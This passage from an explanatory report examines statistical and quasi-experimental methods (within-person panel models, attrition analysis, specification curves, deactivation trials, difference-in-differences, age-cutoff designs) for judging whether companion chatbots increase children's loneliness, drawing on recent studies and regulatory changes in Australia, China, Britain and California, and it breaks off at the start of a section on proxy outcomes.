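score = wave average + stable personal level + temporary deviation.

Ben usually spends three more hours with the chatbot than the average child and scores five points higher on loneliness. At wave 3, his nine hours are the sum of the wave average (5), his usual difference from that average (3) and a deviation specific to that wave (1). His loneliness score of 20 is likewise 16 + 5 − 1. The wave average accounts for whatever affects everyone, such as exam season, and the stable level (the "random intercept") accounts for lasting differences between children.

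The second step uses only the deviations:

loneliness now = a × loneliness before + b × use before + remainder

use now = c × use before + d × loneliness before + remainder.

The numbers a and c measure how much a departure from a child's usual use or loneliness carries over to the next wave. A regulator would look first at b, which shows whether a child who used the chatbot more than usual at one wave is lonelier than usual at the next. If b were 0.5, Ben's extra hour at wave 3 would predict half a point more loneliness at wave 4. The number d measures the reverse influence, from loneliness to later use.

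An older version of the model leaves out the stable level. Ben is lonelier than Ada at every wave and also uses the chatbot more at every wave, and in the older model this lasting difference can appear as an influence of loneliness on chatbot use, or the reverse. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, applied both versions to six waves of data from 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota, covering smoking in films and the adolescents' own smoking. The influences estimated by the two versions differed in size, statistical significance and even sign.

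The newer model needs at least three waves. With two, nobody can tell whether Ben scored high twice because he is generally lonely or because one bad spell had not yet ended. Two measures at two waves give four columns of scores, which have ten variances and covariances. These are just enough to estimate the ten quantities in the older model. The newer model's stable levels add three more: how much children differ in their usual use, how much they differ in their usual loneliness, and how the two are related. That makes 13 unknowns and only ten known values. A third wave gives 21 known values for 20 unknowns. Of 270 studies in a review that Usami describes, 39 percent had only two waves.

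Even with many waves, the model can't remove the influence of events such as Nora's quarrel with her best friend. If she turned to the chatbot that evening but became lonely only gradually, as the invitations stopped, her loneliness would appear in the model as an effect of the chatbot. Rohrer and Murayama stress that within-person results support causal conclusions only if researchers adjust for every such changing influence.

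Slow harm is an even bigger problem for anyone applying the new laws. A child might talk to a chatbot for an hour every evening throughout the study and be lonely the whole time. Neither her use nor her loneliness departs from its usual level, so she contributes almost nothing to b. If the chatbot made her lonely before the first wave, the model includes that harm in her stable level. An estimate of b close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a product protects long-term wellbeing.

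According to *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023), defenders of the older model also object that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences, not short departures from a person's norm. Legislators worry about longer-lasting differences too. But going back to the older model doesn't isolate the slow harm, because that model mixes it with every other reason why Ben and Ada differ. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (2023) rejects these defences.

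The time between surveys also limits what a study can detect. *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral* describes effects that fade quickly, and a survey every four months would probably miss such effects.

### Two measures of loneliness, two answers

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months, with up to four surveys, four months apart. At each wave, between 26 and 30 percent had used a chatbot for social purposes, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). This included asking for advice on life decisions, so someone who had consulted ChatGPT about changing jobs could count as a social user.

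When a single question measured emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and increased use predicted more isolation at the next wave. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains the difference by saying that connection is closer to a stable self-image, which nobody would expect chatbot use to change quickly. That is plausible, but the two results may not really differ. One estimate was statistically significant and the other was not, which can happen by chance even when the true effects are equal. A provider or a critic could quote only the result that suits them, but Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory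 and urge caution.

The researchers also asked about major life events, including moves, break-ups and new relationships, but not about quarrels like Nora's. Break-ups tended to come before a drop in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use. Since a confounder has to affect both, break-ups are unlikely to explain the link.

The finding that loneliness increases chatbot use is the firmer one, because it appeared with both measures. Any survey showing that users are lonelier than non-users therefore partly reflects who turns to chatbots. There is also some evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness. In the randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues, a two-week break from AI reduced loneliness, although most participants used ChatGPT for work.

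Other panels have found less loneliness after more use of technology. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, each additional point of perceived chatbot support predicted 0.071 points less loneliness on the ULS-8 at the next wave, or about 0.9 points per standard deviation. But greater perceived support also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The study used the older model, so lasting differences between students may account for part of either result.

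The newer model can also detect a benefit. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied it to four waves of data from 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 and over, collected between 2011 and 2022. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (a standardised coefficient of −0.07), and loneliness did not predict later use. The data were mostly collected before today's chatbots existed, so the result provides little evidence about a product that people talk to instead of another person.

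### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its adult users in the United States and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. It measured three kinds of engagement: intensity, use for companionship, and willingness to disclose personal matters. Intensity combined how much time users spent on the service with their answers to questions such as whether they would be sorry to lose the chatbots. Wellbeing was the average of each user's answers to six questions.

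With two waves, the team could not separate stable levels from deviations. They instead compared people who had started with the same wellbeing. Their first model contains a direct link from engagement at the start to wellbeing a year later, and an indirect link that runs through engagement at follow-up. To get the indirect link, one multiplies its two steps. Each standard deviation of intensity at the start went with 0.42 more at follow-up, and each standard deviation of intensity at follow-up went with 0.08 less wellbeing, so

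0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03.

A second model divides the link between engagement at follow-up and wellbeing into a part mediated by time spent with people in person and a remainder. The figures below are in standard deviations of wellbeing, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Kind of engagement | From the start, direct | From the start, through later engagement | At follow-up, through time with people | At follow-up, remainder |
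|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03* | −0.02* | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.03 | −0.02* | −0.02* | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 | −0.02* | −0.02* | −0.05 |

All of these are small. The companionship figures come from users' own descriptions of their relationships with the characters. When the team instead measured companionship with a multiple-choice question at the start and a rating at follow-up, the indirect link through later engagement was −0.01 and not significant.

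Zhang and colleagues conclude that less contact with people mainly explains the link between engagement and lower wellbeing, but by their own estimates it explains a smaller part. For intensity, contact accounts for 0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 of a total of about 0.08, a little over a quarter. The remainder is larger, though it was not significant.

Timing weakens the case further. Only the first column of figures relates engagement in one year to wellbeing in the next, and none of its values can be distinguished from zero. The other columns depend on answers that people gave in the same survey. A user who became depressed in the eleventh month would probably see fewer people, talk to the characters more and report lower wellbeing. In the model, this would look like a chatbot crowding out human company, even though depression had caused all three changes. The same correlations would appear if low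 wellbeing made people withdraw and withdrawal led them to the chatbot.

The measure of contact makes this worse, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only at follow-up and so could not adjust for how sociable each user had been a year earlier. Three of the six wellbeing questions concern loneliness, belonging and support from others, and answers to those would vary with time spent with people whatever the chatbot did. The team replaced follow-up engagement with simulated values for some point between the surveys. The link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as the simulated values moved closer to engagement at the start.

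A better test of this explanation would measure chatbot use in the first wave, contact with people in the second and wellbeing in the third, so that each supposed cause comes before its effect. It would also need people who don't use companion chatbots, because everyone in this study used Character.AI at the start.

An earlier survey by the same team suggests that averages across all users may hide important differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that more intense use at first seemed to go with higher wellbeing among the 1,131 Character.AI users surveyed. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, more intense use went with lower wellbeing, most strongly when they had come for companionship. People who were proud of their use did well. The later study's intensity scale includes a question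 about pride, so it may combine factors with opposite links to wellbeing.

### The 743 who did not return

Attrition in the Character.AI study was 62.9 percent, much of it because about 60 percent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where the team had recruited them. The study also lost a disproportionate number of heavy users and of people with high wellbeing. Other things being equal, someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start had 37 percent lower odds of returning, and someone whose wellbeing was one standard deviation above average had 27 percent lower odds.

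This makes the study's simplest figures misleading. They show an apparent large drop in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 out of 7 at the start to 4.41 at follow-up, but the first average covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned, who tended to be less happy to begin with.

Researchers can adjust for differences they recorded at the start, but dropout is a more serious problem when it depends on how users fared afterwards. Suppose a study begins with 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users, heavy use has no effect, and a year later 20 percent of each group are doing badly. Light users return for the follow-up at a rate of 40 percent however they are doing. Among heavy users, 60 percent of those doing badly return, perhaps because they have little else to do, but only 30 percent of the rest do. The researchers would then find 120 of 360 heavy users doing badly,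 or 33 percent, compared with 20 percent of light users, and the apparent harm would be due entirely to dropout. Dropout could also hide a real harm if the heavy users who were doing worst were the ones who left.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on that estimate to the main analysis. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not their wellbeing. The number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific was probably that variable. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from causes they didn't measure.

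Without assumptions about the missing people, the results establish very little. If 20 percent of the 37 percent who returned are doing badly, the share of all starters doing badly is between 7 percent (if all the missing people are fine) and 70 percent (if none are). A regulator who receives a provider's follow-up study should ask for this range before looking at the average.

### Running every defensible analysis

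A company with a year of user data has many reasonable ways to analyse it. It could measure loneliness, general wellbeing or depression, and measure use from logs or self-reports. It could include all ages or only those from 11 to 13. It could choose whether to adjust for each of three background factors, such as family income. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2³ = 96 analyses, and a company that wanted a reassuring result could publish only the most favourable one.

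Specification-curve analysis removes this temptation. The researcher runs all 96 analyses, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve, with the choices behind each one shown underneath. Readers can see the middle of the range and which choices change the result.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski made the method well known in 2019 by applying it to surveys with about 350,000 participants. They found a small negative association between digital technology use and adolescents' wellbeing, as *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* describes. They later applied it to sleep in *Teenage sleep and technology engagement across the week* (2020). According to *Beyond Screen Time*, some researchers concluded from such results that the effects are too small to justify changing policy.

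Critics replied that the choice of analyses had made the association look small. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* objects that several studies with small estimates included television, which has a weaker link with wellbeing than digital media. It also objects to adjusting for things such as physical activity. If teenagers become unhappy because they gave up football for their phones, that adjustment hides part of the harm.

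Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) wrote *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* in response to a companion paper in which Orben and Przybylski used time diaries. They list six of Orben and Przybylski's decisions that they say substantially reduced the association between screen use and well-being. One was to rely on linear correlations, which can miss harm concentrated among the heaviest users. In a simple graph of the same data, twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed.

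The same data can show a tiny correlation and a doubled risk. Suppose that, among 1,000 teenagers, 10 of the 100 heavy users are depressed, as are 45 of the other 900. The rates are 10 percent and 5 percent, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.066, so heavy use "explains" 0.066² ≈ 0.4 percent of the variation in depression. If the link were causal, heavy use would still account for five of the ten cases among heavy users. The critics are right that a small percentage of explained variation is a poor reason to dismiss a harm.

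They haven't shown that the link is causal, though, and they can't do so with a specification curve. If unhappy teenagers turn to their phones, most or all of the 96 analyses are biased, including those in the middle of the curve. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, used the within-person model to get closer to cause and effect. They found that the effects were "small at best", ran in both directions, differed between girls and boys, and depended on the method of analysis. Companion chatbots may have effects of a different size, but researchers will almost certainly have the same argument about what counts as small.

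### Getting closer to a trial

Several designs remove sources of error that the within-person model leaves in. A negative control is a comparison in which the chatbot can't have had any effect. If children who use a chatbot at 14 were already lonelier than non-users at 10, before they had one, the chatbot didn't cause that earlier gap, and at least part of the later gap may have the same origin. Researchers can also use a different product as the control. If time spent on a weather app predicted loneliness as well as time with a companion chatbot did, something other than companionship would probably be responsible. Passing such a test rules out only the errors it could detect. Comparing loneliness at 10, for example, would miss the effect of a quarrel at 13.

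A sibling comparison tests whether a child who uses a chatbot becomes lonelier than a brother or sister who doesn't, with both measured at the same age. This controls for whatever the two share, including their parents' income and much of the atmosphere at home, but not for the reason only one of them wanted a chatbot. It also assumes that one child's use doesn't affect the other, which is doubtful if the child who uses the chatbot spends less time with the other in the evenings. Bailey, Eronen and colleagues (2024) warn that methods designed to solve one problem of causal inference often make others worse, and sibling comparisons are a good example.

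Researchers can also describe the trial they would ideally run and analyse their data as if they had run it. For Nora's age group, they would start with 12- and 13-year-olds who had never used a companion chatbot. Each month they would compare children who began using one with similar children who didn't, and they would keep following those who gave up after a week. Much of the value comes from fixing the starting point. Zhang and colleagues instead recruited people who had already used Character.AI for more than a month, half of them for more than a year, so their study missed anyone who had tried it, felt worse and deleted it.

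Imitating a trial gets harder when use changes over time. Loneliness in June may be a result of using the chatbot in spring and a cause of using it in autumn. Adjusting for June loneliness removes part of the harm done in spring from the estimate, but leaving it out confounds the effect of autumn use. Evidence for Action's *Time-Varying Confounding* explains that ordinary regression can give biased answers for this reason.

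Researchers can avoid this problem by weighting the children. Suppose that of 100 children who are lonely in June, 80 use the chatbot heavily in autumn and 20 don't. Each heavy user gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each of the others a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so that each group counts as 100 lonely children. After doing the same for the children who weren't lonely, researchers have a sample in which June loneliness no longer predicts autumn use, without having held it constant. Rohrer and Murayama consider this family of methods particularly promising, but the weights can balance the groups only on characteristics that researchers measured.

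### Children whom researchers already follow

All of these designs work better with records from before a child's first conversation with a chatbot. Long-running child cohorts routinely collect such records. The British cohort ALSPAC is too old because its participants grew up before today's chatbots existed. A cohort still at primary school could add questions about chatbots now, or ask families to donate usage logs.

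Early records would also help researchers detect slow harm. If they know a child's usual level of loneliness from two or three waves before she became a user, they can see whether that level shifted afterwards. The within-person model can't show this shift for a child who was already a steady user at the first wave.

Cohort surveys tend to be far apart, however. Adolescents in the Tokyo Teen Cohort answered questions at ages 10, 12 and 14. In Usami's analysis of the data, stable differences between children accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in body mass index at age 10 and 55 percent of the variation in sleep duration, but only 25 percent for depressive symptoms. Most of the variation in low mood is therefore temporary or measurement error, and surveys two years apart will miss most of its rise and fall. Researchers would need to add bursts of phone surveys for some cohort members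 and ask what each child uses the chatbot for.

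## What can be learned when access is removed or the rules change?

People in a panel study choose how much to use a chatbot, but sometimes someone else decides. A researcher may pay people to leave a platform, a company may shut teenagers out, or a law may take effect in one state but not the next. A change is a natural experiment if researchers didn't make it and it affects some people but not comparable others. Such changes have been much more common with social media than with companion chatbots, so most of the lessons come from social media.

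### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers randomly divided the 61 percent who would do it for less than $102 into two groups and paid one to leave. Leaving freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of that time watching television alone and some of it seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing ended up 0.09 standard deviations higher than that of the people who stayed.

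Before the 2020 election, Allcott and a larger team that included Meta employees repeated the experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. One group left the platform for six weeks and the other for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved more in the six-week group than in the one-week group, by 0.060 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.041 on Instagram. Exploratory analyses suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

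These effects are small, similar in size to the 0.10 reduction in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when they paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. The first Facebook study also excluded everyone who wanted more than $102, presumably the people who valued Facebook most or found it hardest to give up. In a similar experiment with companion chatbots, the most dependent users would be the most likely to refuse.

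### Leaving alone and leaving together

A teenager who leaves a platform while her friends stay on it may miss the group chat in which they make their plans. If they all leave, there is no group chat to miss. Suppose that a 15-year-old's loneliness on the ULS-8 changes by

2 − 5p,

where p is the share of her friends who leave with her. If she leaves alone, she becomes two points lonelier. If everyone leaves, she becomes three points less lonely. An experiment that removed one teenager at a time would find that the platform protects against loneliness, although these teenagers would all be better off without it.

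Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that most experiments on social media wrongly assume that one participant's result doesn't depend on what happens to other people. The remedy would be to randomise whole circles of friends, but they knew of no trial that had done so.

Taking a product away may also fail to reverse the effects of having used it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of taking the language app Duolingo away from long-time users for a week. They would still speak the language, but it would be absurd to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. The length of the experiment matters too, since smokers who quit are irritable for the first two weeks and healthier only much later.

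A companion chatbot has no group chat, so Nora would lose less if she were the only one to quit. Her classmates' use could still affect her, because a friend who talks to a chatbot all evening isn't available to talk to her. The Duolingo problem also applies in full. If Nora lost two friendships because she used the chatbot for a year, she won't regain them in two weeks without it, so a trial that found no improvement would be weak evidence about the harm done during the year.

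This argument weakens null results, but it isn't evidence of harm. Someone could use it to defend almost any theory about social media against almost any experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want researchers to combine trials with observational studies and models of how people influence one another, and to test a platform's specific features instead of its total effect.

British teenagers described some of these problems in DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), an interview study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For a month, 13- to 17-year-olds limited each app to 15 minutes a day, stayed off social media overnight, deleted the apps, or changed nothing. Many reported sleeping better, and feeling irritable in the first week but calmer afterwards. Several also felt cut off from their friends, which DSIT warns reflects being restricted when their friends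 were not. The study can't estimate the effect of the restrictions, partly because some participants followed a different restriction from the one they were assigned.

### Randomising whole year groups

A month-long interview study was close to the best available evidence on restricting healthy teenagers' social media use. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (January 2026), the summary of the *Feasibility Study*, reports that its 14 researchers found no experiment that had reduced healthy adolescents' time on social media and measured their mental health. They found seven systematic reviews on time spent on social media, only one of which was high-quality, and none on time spent with AI chat applications. They recommend natural experiments and randomised trials as the most effective ways to get causal evidence within two to three years.

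Trials have since begun to fill this gap. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* tested whether 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18 would accept 21 days without smartphones or social media. A much larger trial in Bradford, the IRL (In Real Life) Trial, comes close to what Bak-Coleman and colleagues asked for. According to its entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the team plans to recruit about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 10 to 12 secondary schools. Year groups are randomly assigned to be restricted or unrestricted, with at least one of each in every school.

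Pupils in the restricted years install an app that allows an hour of social media a day and none between 9 pm and 7 am. The others install the same app, but it only records their use. After six weeks the researchers compare the two groups' anxiety, which is the main outcome, and their depression and wellbeing. Since most school friendships are within a year group, a restricted pupil's friends will mostly be restricted too. But six weeks is short, and the two groups will still influence each other through siblings, sports teams and friends in other years.

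Born in Bradford, the research programme that runs the trial, planned to launch it in schools in autumn 2026. The register lists planned enrolment from 7 September 2026 to 31 March 2027 and completion on 31 May 2027, so results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Researchers could use the same design to study companion chatbots by having the app limit those instead. The study would be less efficient, because many pupils in each year would not have been using one.

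### Comparing two changes

Researchers can compare changes in a state that passes a law with changes elsewhere, since they can't randomly assign who the law covers. Suppose one state requires safeguards for companion chatbots and a neighbouring state doesn't. Researchers could measure the average loneliness of young users in both states before the law and a year after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
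|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 16 | 17 | +1 |
| State without the law | 15 | 18 | +3 |

Looking only at the first state, one would conclude that the law made children lonelier. Looking only at the second survey, one would credit the law with a one-point benefit. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law)

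= (17 − 16) − (18 − 15) = −2.

The law reduced loneliness by an estimated two points. Loneliness rose by three points in the state where the law didn't change, so without the new law the first state would have gone from 16 to 19, but it reached only 17. The states don't have to start at the same level, because any permanent difference in loneliness between them cancels out.

This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this directly, because they can't observe the first state's year without the law, but they can check whether the groups moved together earlier. Suppose that in the year before the law, loneliness had risen by one point in the first state and by two in the second. Loneliness was then already rising more slowly in the first state, by a point a year, and half of the estimated effect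 may be that trend continuing. Matching earlier trends are reassuring but not conclusive, since something else could change in the same month as the law.

Another check is a negative control, such as children who never use chatbots. If their loneliness also fell by two points relative to the other state, the cause was probably something other than the law, such as a new school policy or a milder winter. Doing both checks requires a survey that has at least two waves before the law and includes children who never use chatbots.

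### When Facebook came to college

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates of its arrival with a long-running survey of students' health. They could therefore use colleges still without Facebook to estimate how students' mental health would have changed anyway. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

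Selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, but lasting differences between colleges cancel out in the comparison. The researchers also found no sign that mental health at the colleges that got it early had been getting worse before Facebook arrived.

A staggered launch can bias the estimate in a less obvious way. Once every college has Facebook, a simple analysis may compare the colleges that joined late with those that joined early. If Facebook's harm grows over time, students at the early colleges are still getting worse when the late colleges join. The analysis then understates the harm at the late colleges, and in extreme cases can make a harm look like a benefit. Braghieri and colleagues got similar results with newer methods that avoid this comparison.

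Facebook arrived for a whole campus at once, so this study's estimate includes the effects students had on each other and the effect on students who never joined, which the deactivation experiments could not measure. The study also measured the effect of Facebook's arrival without assuming that leaving reverses it. But the students were mostly adults, and the Facebook of 2005 was a much simpler product than today's social media.

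Anyone with a phone could download a companion chatbot on the day of its release, so researchers can't compare colleges that had access with colleges still waiting for it. That leaves them with the occasions when access is removed or restricted.

### Phones in schools

School phone bans show why researchers need to measure wellbeing before the rules change. In the *SMART Schools* study (2025), Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools with stricter or looser phone rules and found no difference in mental wellbeing. They measured each school only once, after its policy was in place. If schools with troubled pupils are quicker to ban phones, the bans could have raised those pupils' wellbeing to the average without the study detecting it.

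Sara Abrahamsson's *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024) used differences in when Norwegian schools introduced bans to estimate the bans' effects, much as Braghieri and colleagues used the arrival of Facebook. After a ban, girls had fewer consultations for psychological symptoms, and bullying fell.

DSIT's reviewers found fairly consistent evidence that phone restrictions improve behaviour at school, for example by reducing screen time and bullying, but weaker evidence that they improve mental health. They point out that mental health also depends on what happens outside school. A pupil whose phone is locked away until 3 pm can still use it until midnight, so a school ban only tests the effect of removing access for part of the day.

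### Australia's ban, three months on

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares survey answers from the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

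Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. It would be a mistake to conclude that social media is harmless, or that a working ban would achieve nothing. Suppose that losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations. The share of account holders fell by about ten percentage points, so the average over all children would rise by

0.103 × 0.10 ≈ 0.01

standard deviations, which is far too little for a survey of 803 to detect. The eSafety Commissioner itself says that the conditions for the policy to work have not yet been met.

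According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the study has no comparison group of children not subject to the ban, because the ban covers the whole country. Better enforcement would not fix this. The regulator plans to compare children who comply with children who don't, but those who give up their accounts probably differ in other ways from those who lie about their age. It therefore expects stronger evidence that the law contributed to changes than that it caused them.

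The evaluation lasts two years, but some of the intended benefits may take five to ten years to appear. The eSafety Commissioner also expects that about half the sample may drop out at each wave. If that happened at the 6-, 12- and 24-month surveys, about 515 of the original 4,121 children would remain. The 12-month survey is due in November and December 2026, and the last one a year later.

### Just under 16 and just over

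Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used the law's age limit to form a comparison group. Children two months short of 16 are barred from having an account, but in most other ways they are like children two months past 16, who are allowed one. A regression discontinuity design fits one line to the outcomes of children below the limit and another to the outcomes of those above it. Any gap between the lines at 16 is an estimate of the ban's effect at that age.

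The researchers followed up 408 of the 436 adolescents recruited. Daily social media use differed by five percentage points at the age limit of 16, but the confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so almost any effect is possible. Only 87 adolescents were close enough to 16 to be included in this analysis, and the study was designed to detect a gap of 45 points.

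Difference-in-differences gives a more striking figure from the same survey. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 or over:

(69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points.

Half of the ban's apparently substantial effect comes from a nine-point increase in daily use in the older group, which had only about 100 members. The estimate assumes that daily use among the younger teenagers would have risen by the same amount without the ban. There was only one survey before the ban, so nobody can check whether the two groups had been following the same trend. Barnes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of an immediate substantial reduction, and they plan another survey for December 2026.

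Even a much larger study at the age limit would miss the collective effects that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. Children just under and just over 16 sit in the same classrooms. If half the class leaves Instagram, those who are allowed to stay will be affected too, so their experience will no longer show what life would have been like without the ban.

Britain plans a similar ban for spring 2027, and researchers there have started earlier. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026) describes a study of 4,000 children and their parents that will collect data before and after the ban. The study combines four long-running studies in England, Scotland and Wales. One of these recruited pregnant women in the Wirral between 2006 and 2008, has followed their families since, and will now add younger siblings. A national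 ban still leaves no unaffected region within Britain for comparison, but researchers can use the families' long histories to see which children respond differently.

### Character.AI closes to minors

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and it limited their daily use in the meantime. This created a large natural experiment, because many teenagers lost access to a companion chatbot within a month for reasons unrelated to how any one of them was doing.

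The best comparison group is users who had just turned 18 and could keep using the system. Researchers would compare how loneliness changed among 17-year-old and 18-year-old users. Turning 18 also brings other changes, such as leaving school, so they should repeat the comparison for the previous year, when both ages had access. If the difference between the two ages appeared only in the winter of 2025, losing access is the most likely cause.

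Researchers can no longer collect the necessary baseline. They would need surveys from before November 2025 that happened to ask teenagers about companion chatbots, linked if possible to the company's records of who used the service and how much. Preserving those records is urgent because they could be deleted. The year-long study by Zhang and colleagues can't provide this baseline because it included only adults. Asking teenagers today how lonely they were in 2025 would be a poor substitute.

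Some 17-year-olds had claimed to be adults and kept their access, and others moved to another app, which would make the effect of losing a companion look smaller than it is. The suddenness of the loss may also cause distress. If the teenagers were lonelier in December, the chatbot might have been protecting them from loneliness, or they might have become dependent on it and missed it. Only repeated measurements over the following months could help to distinguish the two.

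Character.AI shut out minors 15 days before Australia's social media ban began, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes. Between 23 and 40 percent of the adolescents in each age group told Barnes and colleagues that they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban, and only 8 to 12 percent had spent more. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared that children would replace social media with chatbots. However, the decline also appeared among those aged 16 or over, who were covered by Character.AI's decision but not by the ban. We can't tell from the survey whether either change caused the decline or the novelty of AI companions had worn off.

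### China's personas disappear

When China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026, Doubao and Qwen closed their user-built personas. A natural study would compare people who had talked to a persona with people who had used the same apps only for homework or searches. Only the first group lost a companion, so the study would estimate the effect of losing the personas. It would not evaluate the rules as a whole, because they apply to everyone in the country.

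The baseline would have to come from spring 2026 or earlier. School surveys may contain measures of loneliness or depression, and the companies' logs would show who used personas. Here too, someone needs to preserve the logs now and get permission to link them to the surveys.

The parallel trends assumption is doubtful here because Folk and Dunn found that loneliness tends to come before chatbot use. Suppose people take up a persona when they are four points lonelier than usual, and half of that increase passes within three months whatever they do. Recent persona users would improve by two points after July even if the closure had no effect, while people who only did homework with the app would stay the same. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the improvement to the closure. They could reduce this error by studying only people who had used a persona for a year or more, and by checking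 whether their loneliness was stable before July.

The mid-July date also complicates the comparison, because children's sleep and who they spend time with change during the school holidays anyway. Surveys should therefore compare one spring with another. If users moved to the smaller apps that stayed open, the study would measure the effect of switching products, not of losing access.

### California in July 2027

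Of these three chances, only California's still allows researchers to collect a proper baseline, because most operators' duties under SB 1119 begin on 1 July 2027. The question is also different because children will keep their chatbots, which the law is supposed to make safer. A study could therefore test whether chatbots with the new safeguards "protect" children in the relative sense of doing less harm than the old product.

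The comparison group would be children in states without similar rules. New York, Oregon and Washington are unsuitable because their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Iowa is also unsuitable because its law starts on the same day as most of California's duties. Researchers should recruit children who already use companion chatbots, along with some who don't, in California and several comparison states. Averaging over all children would dilute the effect, as it did in Australia.

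At least two surveys should take place before July, for example in January and April 2027, with more in the same months of 2028 and 2029. They should measure loneliness, sleep, contact with friends and dependence, and record which products each child uses. With two early surveys, researchers can check whether these outcomes were already diverging between the states. They can learn less about seasonal patterns, which is a reason to use existing cohorts with older data where possible.

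The greatest threat is that companies will change their products everywhere, because running one version is often cheaper than maintaining a special one for California. If a company introduced the same safeguards in Texas on the same day, and children in both states benefited equally, difference-in-differences would estimate an effect of zero even if the safeguards worked. Early compliance would also shrink the estimate, because the "before" survey in April would already include some of the effect.

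Researchers therefore need a dated record of which safeguards were active in each state, and for which ages. Test accounts in several states could provide part of this record without the companies' help. If a company changed its product nationwide, researchers can't compare states for that product, but they may still be able to compare products whose companies acted in different months.

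## Can short-term signs stand in for long-term outcomes?

A study of California's law won't have results until 2028, and companies will have launched many new chatbots by then. A regulator ruling on one of them needs a sign that researchers can measure within weeks. A proxy is an early, easily measured sign used in place of a later outcome. Medical researchers use proxies because they make trials easier, faster and cheaper, according to NIH, the American government's medical research agency.

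Some short-term signs are well-tested proxies for long-term outcomes. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) points out that patients feel no benefit from lower blood pressure. But trials had amply shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood pressure drug only had to lower blood pressure. Statisticians call a proxy that has passed tests for this use a validated surrogate. Relying on a proxy without such tests can be dangerous, even if it is very plausible.

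### Steadier hearts, more deaths

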